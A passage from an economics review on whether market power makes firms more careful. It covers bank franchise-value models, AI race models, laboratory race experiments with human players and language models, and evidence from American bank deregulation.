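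These laws protected managers from takeovers, not from competitors. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* found that after laws of the same kind passed, operating performance fell significantly only in industries with little competition, where wages, overheads and input costs all rose. In banking, *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry* (Berger and Hannan, 1998) found that banks in concentrated markets were less efficient at controlling their costs. Together these studies are good evidence that shelter from competition allows slack, though none of them measured safety.

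Slack could make a firm safer or less safe. A manager who wants a quiet life may be happy to pay for spare parts, extra inspectors and a relaxed schedule, particularly if an accident would end the manager's own career. Staff may want these things too, and providing them can avoid conflict as easily as raising wages. A firm in a competitive market might see the same spending as waste and cut it.

But safety also takes effort and conflict. Someone has to close an ageing plant, stop a popular project or tell a senior engineer that a design is wrong. The managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied avoided decisions of this kind, and the old plants they kept open may have been more dangerous than new ones. Slack is therefore more likely to help where a firm can buy safety, and to hurt where managers have to look for bad news or where the harm would appear only after they have retired.

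Managers whose jobs are in danger may behave differently. In *Corporate Control, Portfolio Choice, and the Decline of Banking*, Gorton and Rosen (1992) offered another explanation for the American bank failures of the 1980s. In Keeley's account, shareholders gamble at the expense of the deposit insurer, whereas in Gorton and Rosen's model the manager chooses the loans and receives a private benefit while employed. Shareholders can see whether the loans are safe or risky, but not whether the manager has any good lending opportunities. They may dismiss the manager or take their capital out of banking.

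In a healthy industry, a manager can usually keep the job by being cautious. As competitors from outside banking took away the good business, more managers were left with poor opportunities. Caution was no longer enough to reassure shareholders, and some managers did better by making excessively risky loans, which they could fund because deposit insurance kept money coming in. In this model, the manager's job works like a small franchise, and it can encourage caution or gambling depending on what the manager must do to keep it.

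Gorton and Rosen tested the model against data on who owned the shares of large bank holding companies. The pattern fitted a conflict between shareholders and entrenched managers, whom they found hard to remove, rather than gambling by shareholders. But Gorton and Rosen studied only banks with adequate capital. When a bank's equity is nearly gone, its managers and outside owners both gain from a gamble, so Keeley's explanation may still hold for the banks closest to failure. Restoring rents would make gambling shareholders more careful, but if entrenched managers were the problem, higher rents might only make them harder to remove.

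### What each model predicts

The table below shows what each model predicts when competition increases. The row for Martynova and colleagues assumes that competition lowers the profits of the core business.

| Model | What competition changes | Effect on care | Effect on the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellmann and colleagues; Repullo | Franchise value falls | Banks gamble more | Rises |
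| Boyd and de Nicoló | Loan rates fall | Borrowers choose safer projects | Falls |
| Martinez-Miera and Repullo | Loan rates and interest income fall | Borrowers choose safer projects | Usually falls, then rises |
| Arping | Franchise value falls and failure becomes more likely | More care at banks with little debt; possibly less at others | Rises |
| Martynova and colleagues | Core profit and borrowing limits fall | Banks make fewer and smaller side gambles | Falls |
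| Quiet life (Hicks) | Managers have less slack | Depends on whether safety needs money or effort | No clear prediction |
| Gorton and Rosen | Good lending opportunities become scarcer | Managers with poor opportunities gamble to keep their jobs | Rises |

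## Theory: when the rent is a prize for taking the risk

A firm may also gamble to win rents that it does not yet have. In the base example, suppose that the risky project, if it succeeds, also brings a prize worth W, such as the lead in a new market. The safe project is still worth 2 + V to the owners, but the risky one is now worth 3.6 + 0.6(V + W). They choose the safe project only when

0.4V > 1.6 + 0.6W.

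A prize of 10 raises the threshold that V must exceed for the owners to choose the safe project from 4 to 19. Prospective rents therefore make owners more willing to gamble, whereas existing rents make them more cautious. Tobin's q doesn't distinguish between the two because it is based on market value. For example, a firm with a franchise of 20 and no prospect of a prize is worth 22 to its owners, who choose the safe project. A firm with no franchise and a chance at a prize of 31 is worth about the same, but its owners gamble.

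### Incumbents and new products

This example assumes that the prize adds to the old franchise rather than replacing it, and that no rival takes that franchise while the firm avoids the risk. Economists who study innovation have questioned both assumptions.

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist's new product often displaces its old one, so the monopolist gains only the difference in profit. This is the *replacement effect*. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year and a better product would raise that to 15. An outsider that introduced the product would earn 8 and leave the monopolist with 3. The monopolist would gain 5 and the outsider 8, so the outsider has more reason to develop the product.

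Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) considered a monopolist that knows the outsider will get the product unless it acts first. The monopolist then compares earning 15 with earning 3, instead of with earning 10, so it would pay up to 12 for the product, while the outsider would still pay up to 8. Because of this *pre-emption effect*, the monopolist would pay more than the outsider whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors combined, which here means 15 against 11.

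Arrow, Gilbert and Newbery were writing about research spending, but the same incentives apply to safety if a firm can release a product first by skipping tests. If a successful gamble in the base example replaces the old franchise with the prize, the risky project is worth 3.6 + 0.6W. With a prize of 10, the owners then choose safety once V exceeds 7.6, compared with 19 before, so the replacement effect makes an incumbent more cautious.

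For the pre-emption effect, suppose that the prize adds to the franchise again, but that a rival will take the franchise with probability z if the firm chooses the safe project. The owners now choose safety only when

(0.4 − z)V > 1.6 + 0.6W.

If z is 0.2 and the prize is 10, V has to exceed 38 for the firm to be careful. If z is above 0.4, the firm is more likely to lose its franchise by waiting than by gambling, so no franchise is large enough to make it careful. Market power therefore encourages caution only if the firm is likely enough to keep it while rivals take risks.

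### Racing to be first

The best-known early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), leaves out existing rents. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Many later models build on it.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the teams' *enmity*. When e is 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and when it is 1, they find losing as bad as a disaster.

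Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only adds a risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when all of them know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

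| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. There is an exception when capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

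The model assumes that safety trades off against speed and that only the winner's safety counts. It derives how far the teams cut safety. Existing rents could enter the model through enmity, e. A company whose present business would survive a rival's victory loses less by coming second, so its enmity is lower. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the model to firms, a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster that damages the wider economy.

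Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced part of this effect to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees a win. If luck also plays a part, the race is usually safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning. Public knowledge of everyone's capability is then often safer than private knowledge, since teams that learn they are far apart compete less. A winner-take-all prize is therefore most dangerous when a small lead is enough to win it.

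### How much the prize matters

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI labs that each have a business to lose as well as a prize to win. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while AI is itself speeding up AI research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize.

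B and Π play roughly the parts of V and W in the base example. The balance between them has a large effect on the labs' behaviour:

| Size of the prize | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 8% | 49% |
| 3 times B | 50% | 75% |
| 9 times B | 95% | 81% |

Only the ratio of B to Π affects how the labs behave. If both grew tenfold, the labs would behave exactly as before, because both their potential loss and their potential gain would be ten times as large. A richer industry is more careful in this model only if a larger share of its wealth is safe from rivals.

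Slowing down helps because it gives safety research more time. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A racing lab accepts another month of delay if that would reduce H, were all the labs to slow down equally, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the total value at stake, and κ the extent to which an early finish improves a lab's odds. The first term grows with N because a catastrophe would destroy every lab, but each lab counts only its own loss. The second term comes from the prize. With three labs, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.0825, and the prize accounts for 0.075 of it. If a single rule set the same pace for all the labs to maximise their joint value, the hurdle would be only 0.0025, because no lab's odds change when all slow down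 together.

Racing labs get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 months for labs under the common rule. Gan then removed the two causes of racing one at a time.

| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the full cost of the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| A lottery decides who gets the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
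| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. But if the labs already count the full harm from the hazard, the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. When Gan started from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the shares fell to 69 and 20 percent, an average of 44 percent.

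These percentages rest on assumed inputs and are not estimates for the real industry. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model does show that, if labs race that fast at such high risk, impatience and disregard for each other's losses are not enough to explain it. The model leaves out income from customers, so it cannot show whether current profits make a lab careful. It also leaves out harm to everyone except the labs, so even the pace under the common rule may be too fast for society.

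### More rivals and more money

A single lab in Gan's model has nobody to race, and the formula gives it the same hurdle as the common rule. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures assume that extra labs add to the total hazard only if they change the pace. When Gan gave each lab a fixed hazard, labs sometimes slowed as their number grew, but the total risk still rose in every case from one lab to five. The monopolist is safest because it has no rival, and it would be just as safe if it earned half as much.

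*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of the number of firms from the effect of each firm's resources. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could bring a catastrophe ("doom"). Spreading the same total resources over more firms therefore shifts resources from safety to speed, and makes AGI more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

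There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, that it has a 30% chance of bringing doom, and that every firm loses 30 if doom occurs. The winner can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, while a firm that drops out and lets its rival build AGI can expect −9. Both firms would be better off if neither built AGI, but each would rather build it than have the other do so. Dziuda gave the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, saying that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part.

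Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the critical number. Below it, extra money can make AGI safer because firms spend part of it on safety, but above it, extra money makes doom more likely. High profits might therefore help in a concentrated industry and do damage in a crowded one. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regulator would need to know whether the industry was above the critical number, which depends on quantities nobody can yet measure, such as the chance of doom.

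*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also derives conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", under which firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. A larger shared catastrophe does not necessarily restrain them, but well-designed private liability might. Nobody could collect damages if the world ended, but the same failure could instead cause a smaller disaster that the firm would survive and have to pay for, and a developer cannot know in advance which it will be.

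### When to release a new system

A monopolist can also be reckless. In the model of Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a developer can release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. A safe system earns the developer 1 in each period and benefits its customers by C. An unsafe one does harm of D, for which the developer pays L. The monopolist's timing is best for society when

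L = D / (1 + C).

If C is 3 and D is 200, the right liability is 50. A monopolist that paid only 20 would release some systems too early. One that paid the full 200 would be too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but collect only a quarter of the benefit. Losing its franchise in an accident would act like extra liability.

Choi and colleagues then added a second firm. The two share the market equally if they release at the same time. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps a share k of the market when its rival arrives. In an example that applies their formulas, the firms use similar technology, so their systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 10 percent. Harm would cost a lone seller 10. Testing takes one period and reveals whether the systems are safe. Releasing immediately therefore has an expected first-period payoff of 0.9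 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and the firms would jointly earn the most by waiting. The table shows each firm's total expected profit.

| Share kept by the first firm | Rival waits: wait / release | Rival releases: wait / release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 / 0.395 | 0.405 / 0.40 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.40 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.18 / 0.40 | Both release |

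In the bottom row each firm releases regardless of what the other does, and both end up with 0.40 instead of 0.45. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the middle row a firm releases only because it fears that the other will. The race becomes more likely as the first firm's advantage grows. It also becomes more likely as the two technologies become more alike, because there is then a greater chance that both turn out safe and compete in the second period.

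The opposite can happen if testing is unreliable. Suppose the chance of danger is 14 percent, tests catch an unsafe system three times in four, and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. The firms would jointly earn 0.32 by releasing and 0.25 by waiting. But a firm that releases alone can expect to lose 0.02, because it bears all the first-period risk while its rival learns from the result, so neither releases. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, though entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profits. When the possible harm to society is large, waiting is usually better.

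In the main model, competition divides the market without lowering prices, so two firms with safe systems together earn as much as a monopolist would. The firms race because they can take rents from each other, even though the industry's total rents are intact. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm, which would not be possible if the AI had escaped human control.

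### Slowing down together

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each competitor chooses only once, so it cannot respond when a rival slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

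The outcome depends on the hazard that the firms face if they race ahead of safety research. The simplest case has a constant hazard h:

- If h < (1 − g)(α − β), they race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If h > (1 − g)α, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, since a firm would gain by slowing down.
- In between, either outcome can persist.

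If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these values, both firms would prefer that they both pace themselves, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by continuing to race. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival would respond by pacing itself too.

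This model is close to the franchise-value argument, since the firms hold back to protect their future profits. Where the hazard grows with the firms' lead over safety research, patient firms are also more likely to hold back. But as in Gan's model, multiplying all profits by ten would change nothing. A firm is more tempted to race if its profits grow quickly with capability (a large α), and α can be large whether its profits today are large or small.

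Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that develop systems internally before releasing them. In the middle range, with a limited hazard, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if this delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. Knowledge about rivals can make firms safer when they can use it to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found such knowledge dangerous, but their teams could use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety.

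One cautious firm reduces the risk less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, if a single lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If such measures led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall only to 54 percent, because the labs would respond to the extra safety by racing faster.

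Gan found that labs would also slow to the common pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead by moving faster. In practice labs publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, in this case less market power over new discoveries makes firms more careful. A government-enforced slowdown could instead increase market power, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect it to protect incumbents' rents. By the condition with z above, that protection could itself make incumbents more cautious, at a cost to their customers.

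### Everyday errors

Firms can compete by making fewer mistakes as well as by racing to be first. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice or offends someone, which costs the agency money or damages its reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

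Tsoy assumed that agencies have fewer accidents as they buy more training data, and that each agency bears the cost of its own accidents. Under these assumptions, competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others, and it ignores what they lose. By Tsoy's formulas, if two agencies offer very similar services (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical), an agency that cuts its accident costs gains 1.8 times as much as the two gain together.

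But stronger competition does not always increase safety spending. When more agencies share a market, each sells less and so gains less from making its chatbot safer. If their services are moderately similar (0.5 on the same scale), going from two agencies to ten cuts this gain by more than half. The supplier's incentive grows with the number of agencies, because one improvement to its model benefits every agency that uses it. With enough agencies, the supplier may invest so much in safety that the agencies invest nothing. It can still spend less than is best for the industry, because it has to bargain over its fees and collects only part of the benefit.

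Tsoy's result depends on accidents hurting the firm soon enough to affect its decisions, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Trout makes a similar distinction for the leading AI companies. Customers want reliable models, so spending on safety is often hard to separate from spending on quality, and fierce competition should reduce many kinds of accident. Trout argues, however, that the companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, work that might serve their long-term interests but does little to help them compete for market share.

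## Laboratory experiments on races and risk

Models of AI races assume that competitors work out what is in their interest and then do it, but people may misjudge the odds, copy each other or hate losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this assumption in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by paying volunteers to play a race game based on these models.

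### A race for two pounds

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The software paired the players at random, and each took the role of a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

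Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid a few points:

| Player's choice | If the rival chose Safe | If the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe choices had a cost only at the end, when a winner or a tied player might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

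chance of a setback = cap × (Unsafe choices / rounds played)

The cap was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser of a race never faced a setback.

To see the incentives, suppose the cap is 60 percent and the race ends after its ninth round. In one pair, both players have always chosen Safe and are level going into that round. In another, one player is a step ahead after choosing Unsafe twice against a rival who never did. The table shows each player's expected total earnings.

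| Position before round nine | Choice | If the rival chooses Safe | If the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Safe | 59.0 | 8.6 |
| Level | Unsafe | 103.0 | 56.0 |
| One step ahead | Safe | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| One step ahead | Unsafe | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| One step behind | Safe | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| One step behind | Unsafe | 9.6 | 9.2 |

If two players are level and only one chooses Unsafe, that player wins by half a step. The winner earns 110.4 points with a 6.7 percent (60/9) risk of a setback, for an average of 103.0 points. Choosing Safe would have meant a tie and 59 points. A player who is ahead can choose Safe and still win, even if the rival gains half a step. A player who is behind will lose either way, so choosing Unsafe earns slightly more and adds no risk. The rules therefore give leaders a reason to be careful and laggards a reason to be reckless, at least in the last round.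 In earlier rounds, a laggard may still catch up and a leader may want a bigger lead.

### What the players did

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the cap was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they were not. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

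The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. They ran the groups on different dates, and 69 percent of players in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. These differences may explain part of the gap between 64 and 56 percent. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age and sex, the cap had no significant effect after the first round.

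People responded surprisingly little to a large danger. In the group with a cap of 90 percent, players chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always did so for nine rounds would expect 6.8 points each, while two who always chose Safe would earn 59. Even against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player would do better to fall half a step behind on purpose and match the rival from then on, which would earn 16.6 points without any risk.

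They responded much more to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect of position was less clear, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. That estimate was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, a bigger lead was instead estimated to go with slightly more Unsafe play.

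It also suggests a cause that the experiment could not establish. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the cap. The prize was the same for everyone, and players gained their leads by choosing Unsafe, so people who were already inclined to take risks tended to be in front. The researchers describe the effects of position and of the rival's behaviour as associations, which they found by exploring the data after their predictions had failed. They would have had to give some players a head start at random to measure the effect of a lead, and vary the prize to measure its effect.

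### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 the same two researchers, working with a larger team, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time. Human players chose it 56 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was the closest model, at 54 percent.

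Human play was more varied than GPT-5-nano's, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Some models also responded far more strongly to the cap than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the cap was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. The rival's last move best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move.

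Instructions had an even larger effect. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The team also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither chose it steadily more often as the number of players rose. Extra players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, which makes this a poor test of crowding. In these larger races GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, much as the human study's title would suggest. But when the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably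 arose because players who often choose Unsafe end up in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The team checked this on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better. Even if they do, their choices would show only how a model plays a game under a particular prompt, not how careful OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is as a company.

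### Do leaders play safe?

Economists had been running simpler contests for years. In one, reported in *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2008) had two people each choose between a safe and a risky strategy. Their theory predicted that the choice would depend on the size of any lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. Most players behaved roughly as predicted.

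A simple case shows why the link between the gambles matters. Suppose that each gamble has the same average result as playing safe, that its outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the laggard gambles. The variance of the final gap between the players is

- σ² if the leader plays safe
- 2σ²(1 − ρ) if the leader gambles too

where ρ is the correlation between the gambles. The leader wants the gap to vary as little as possible, and so should gamble whenever ρ is above 0.5. If the lead equals σ, a leader who plays safe wins 84 percent of the time. A leader who takes an unrelated gamble wins 76 percent of the time, but one whose gamble has a correlation of 0.9 with the laggard's wins 99 percent. An AI developer that is ahead might copy a rival's shortcut for the same reason, since the lead survives whether the shortcut works for both or fails for both.

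There is no general rule that leaders play safe and laggards gamble. Lee and Wang (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, modeled a tournament in which either player will sometimes take a risk on purpose, and players in their laboratory followed the model 78 percent of the time. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied two-game professional soccer ties and found hardly any extra risk-taking by teams that were behind after the first game.

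### Larger fields and fewer winners

The number of rivals is more relevant to the policy question than the size of a lead, and the results on it agree better. Gürtler, Struth and Thon, in *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022), studied actions that improve performance immediately but may lead to a large loss, as skipping a safety test can. In their model, people take more risk when they have more competitors, and data from professional biathlon races supported this prediction. In *Risk-taking in tournaments* (2016), Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann found that people took more risk when a smaller share of contestants could win. The players seemed to follow simple rules of thumb and give little thought to what the others would do.

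*No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) reports the clearest experiment, because taking any risk in its contest was a mistake. Each of 192 Norwegian students started a round with 100 points and could bet some of them in a lottery with a 20 percent chance of winning. A winning bet returned four times the stake in the three versions of the contest shown below, and ten times in a fourth. The student in each group with the most points won a cash prize. The best bet is zero, however many rivals there are. Against three rivals who all bet, for example, a student who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51 percent of the time, while a bet has only a 20 percent chance of winning the lottery.

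| Contestants | Learned the winner's total each round | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17.8 | 63% |
| 4 | No | 36.7 | 28% |
| 4 | Yes | 50.5 | 20% |

The average bet doubled when the number of contestants doubled. Eriksen and Kvaløy also raised the prize from 50 to 100 kroner to keep average winnings the same, so some of the increase may be due to the larger prize. Students also bet more after learning that the winner of the previous round had finished with a high total. That winner had often been lucky in the lottery, and the students did not hear about the people who had bet and lost. Firms in a real industry can likewise see a rival's successful gamble more easily than the failures of companies that have since disappeared.

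Contests can also lead people to continue bad projects. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) had players act as managers who could stop a project that was losing money on average. Managers who are paid only for beating others have a reason to let such a project run in the hope of a lucky streak, and players took risks in every version of the contest.

### A lead is not a franchise

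A lead in a race is like franchise value in that it gives the leader much more to lose from a setback. In the ninth-round example, the player who is a step ahead can expect about 97 points and the one who is behind fewer than 10. But nearly all of the leader's expected points come from a prize not yet won. Unlike market power, a lead does not raise a player's income from each round, and the rival can erase a one-step lead by choosing Unsafe twice while the leader chooses Safe twice. In business, the leader may also lack market power. A developer with the best model may be losing money, while an older company with captive customers earns large rents from a worse one.

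The AI race experiment leaves out other factors that matter to the franchise-value hypothesis. Players could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. Each decided alone, within two minutes, with no engineers to object and no board to answer to. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A player who fell behind could be reckless without penalty, whereas a real company that is losing a race can still cause an accident.

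A future experiment could add a franchise directly. Suppose that each player also owned a business worth V points, which a setback would destroy. With a cap of 60 percent, a player who was level before the ninth and last round, and expected the rival to choose Safe, would choose Safe too only if

59 + V > 0.933 × (110.4 + V)

which requires V to be more than about 660 points, or £13. The business would have to be worth over six times the prize, because half a step decides the race and one Unsafe choice adds so little risk. Researchers could vary V, the prize, the number of rivals and a random head start one at a time. None of the experiments above gave players an established income that they could lose.

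## Bank deregulation as a natural experiment

American banks, unlike the players in these experiments, had an established income to lose. From the 1970s to the 1990s, states threatened that income by letting in new competitors. Economists have used these changes in the law to test whether banks that face more competition take more risk.

Comparing banks in more and less competitive markets would not show whether market power makes them safer. According to Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, a thriving local economy can attract new banks and increase lending, so the two may rise together even if neither causes the other. A researcher may also conclude that low profits led a bank to make bad loans when the bad loans caused the low profits. Ideally, someone would set the barriers to new banks at random in otherwise identical towns. A change in the law is the nearest substitute, because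 state legislatures rarely consider any one bank's loans when they open a market.

In 1975, according to Jayaratne's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, no state let holding companies from other states buy its banks, and only 14 let banks open branches anywhere in the state. By 1990, every state but Hawaii allowed such purchases, and all but three allowed statewide branching. The federal Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 removed most of the remaining limits. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare banks whose markets had just opened with banks whose markets were still closed.

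The method fails if legislators act because their banks are in trouble. A state with many weak banks might invite outsiders to buy them, and competition would then seem to have caused the weakness. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) checked for this in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* and found that the riskiness of a state's banks over the previous one to three years did not predict when the state would let in banks from elsewhere.

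### Keeley's two links

Keeley tested both of his claims, that competition lowers franchise value and that lower franchise value leads to greater risk. He used data from 1970 to 1986 on the 85 large bank holding companies and measured franchise value by q.

For the first link, he compared banks under different state branching laws and found that q was lower where the laws were looser. For the second, he related q to two signs of risk. Banks with a lower q had less capital, measured at market value, and paid more interest on large certificates of deposit. These certificates are fixed-term deposits too big for the insurance to cover in full, so their holders lose money if the bank fails and demand more interest from a risky bank. If they expect a bank to fail one year in a hundred, and to lose a fifth of their money if it does, they need an extra 0.2 percentage points of interest a year.

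The finding on capital is weaker evidence than it seems, because q and the capital ratio are both calculated from the market value of the bank's shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95 on its books. If its shares are worth 5, q is 1.00 and its capital is 5 percent of the market value of its assets. If the shares rise to 8, q and capital rise by nearly the same amount, to 1.03 and 7.8 percent, even though the bank has done nothing differently.

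Interest rates on large deposits do not have this problem, but they reflect how likely the bank is to fail rather than how carefully it behaves. A bank with a valuable franchise may be safer simply because it earns more, or because a rival would buy it if it got into trouble. In Arping's model, a bank can become less likely to fail while taking less care.

Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, date the decline in charter values that Keeley described to the 1960s and 1970s. Most states still restricted branching in 1975, so much of the decline must have had causes other than looser branching laws, such as competition from outside banking.

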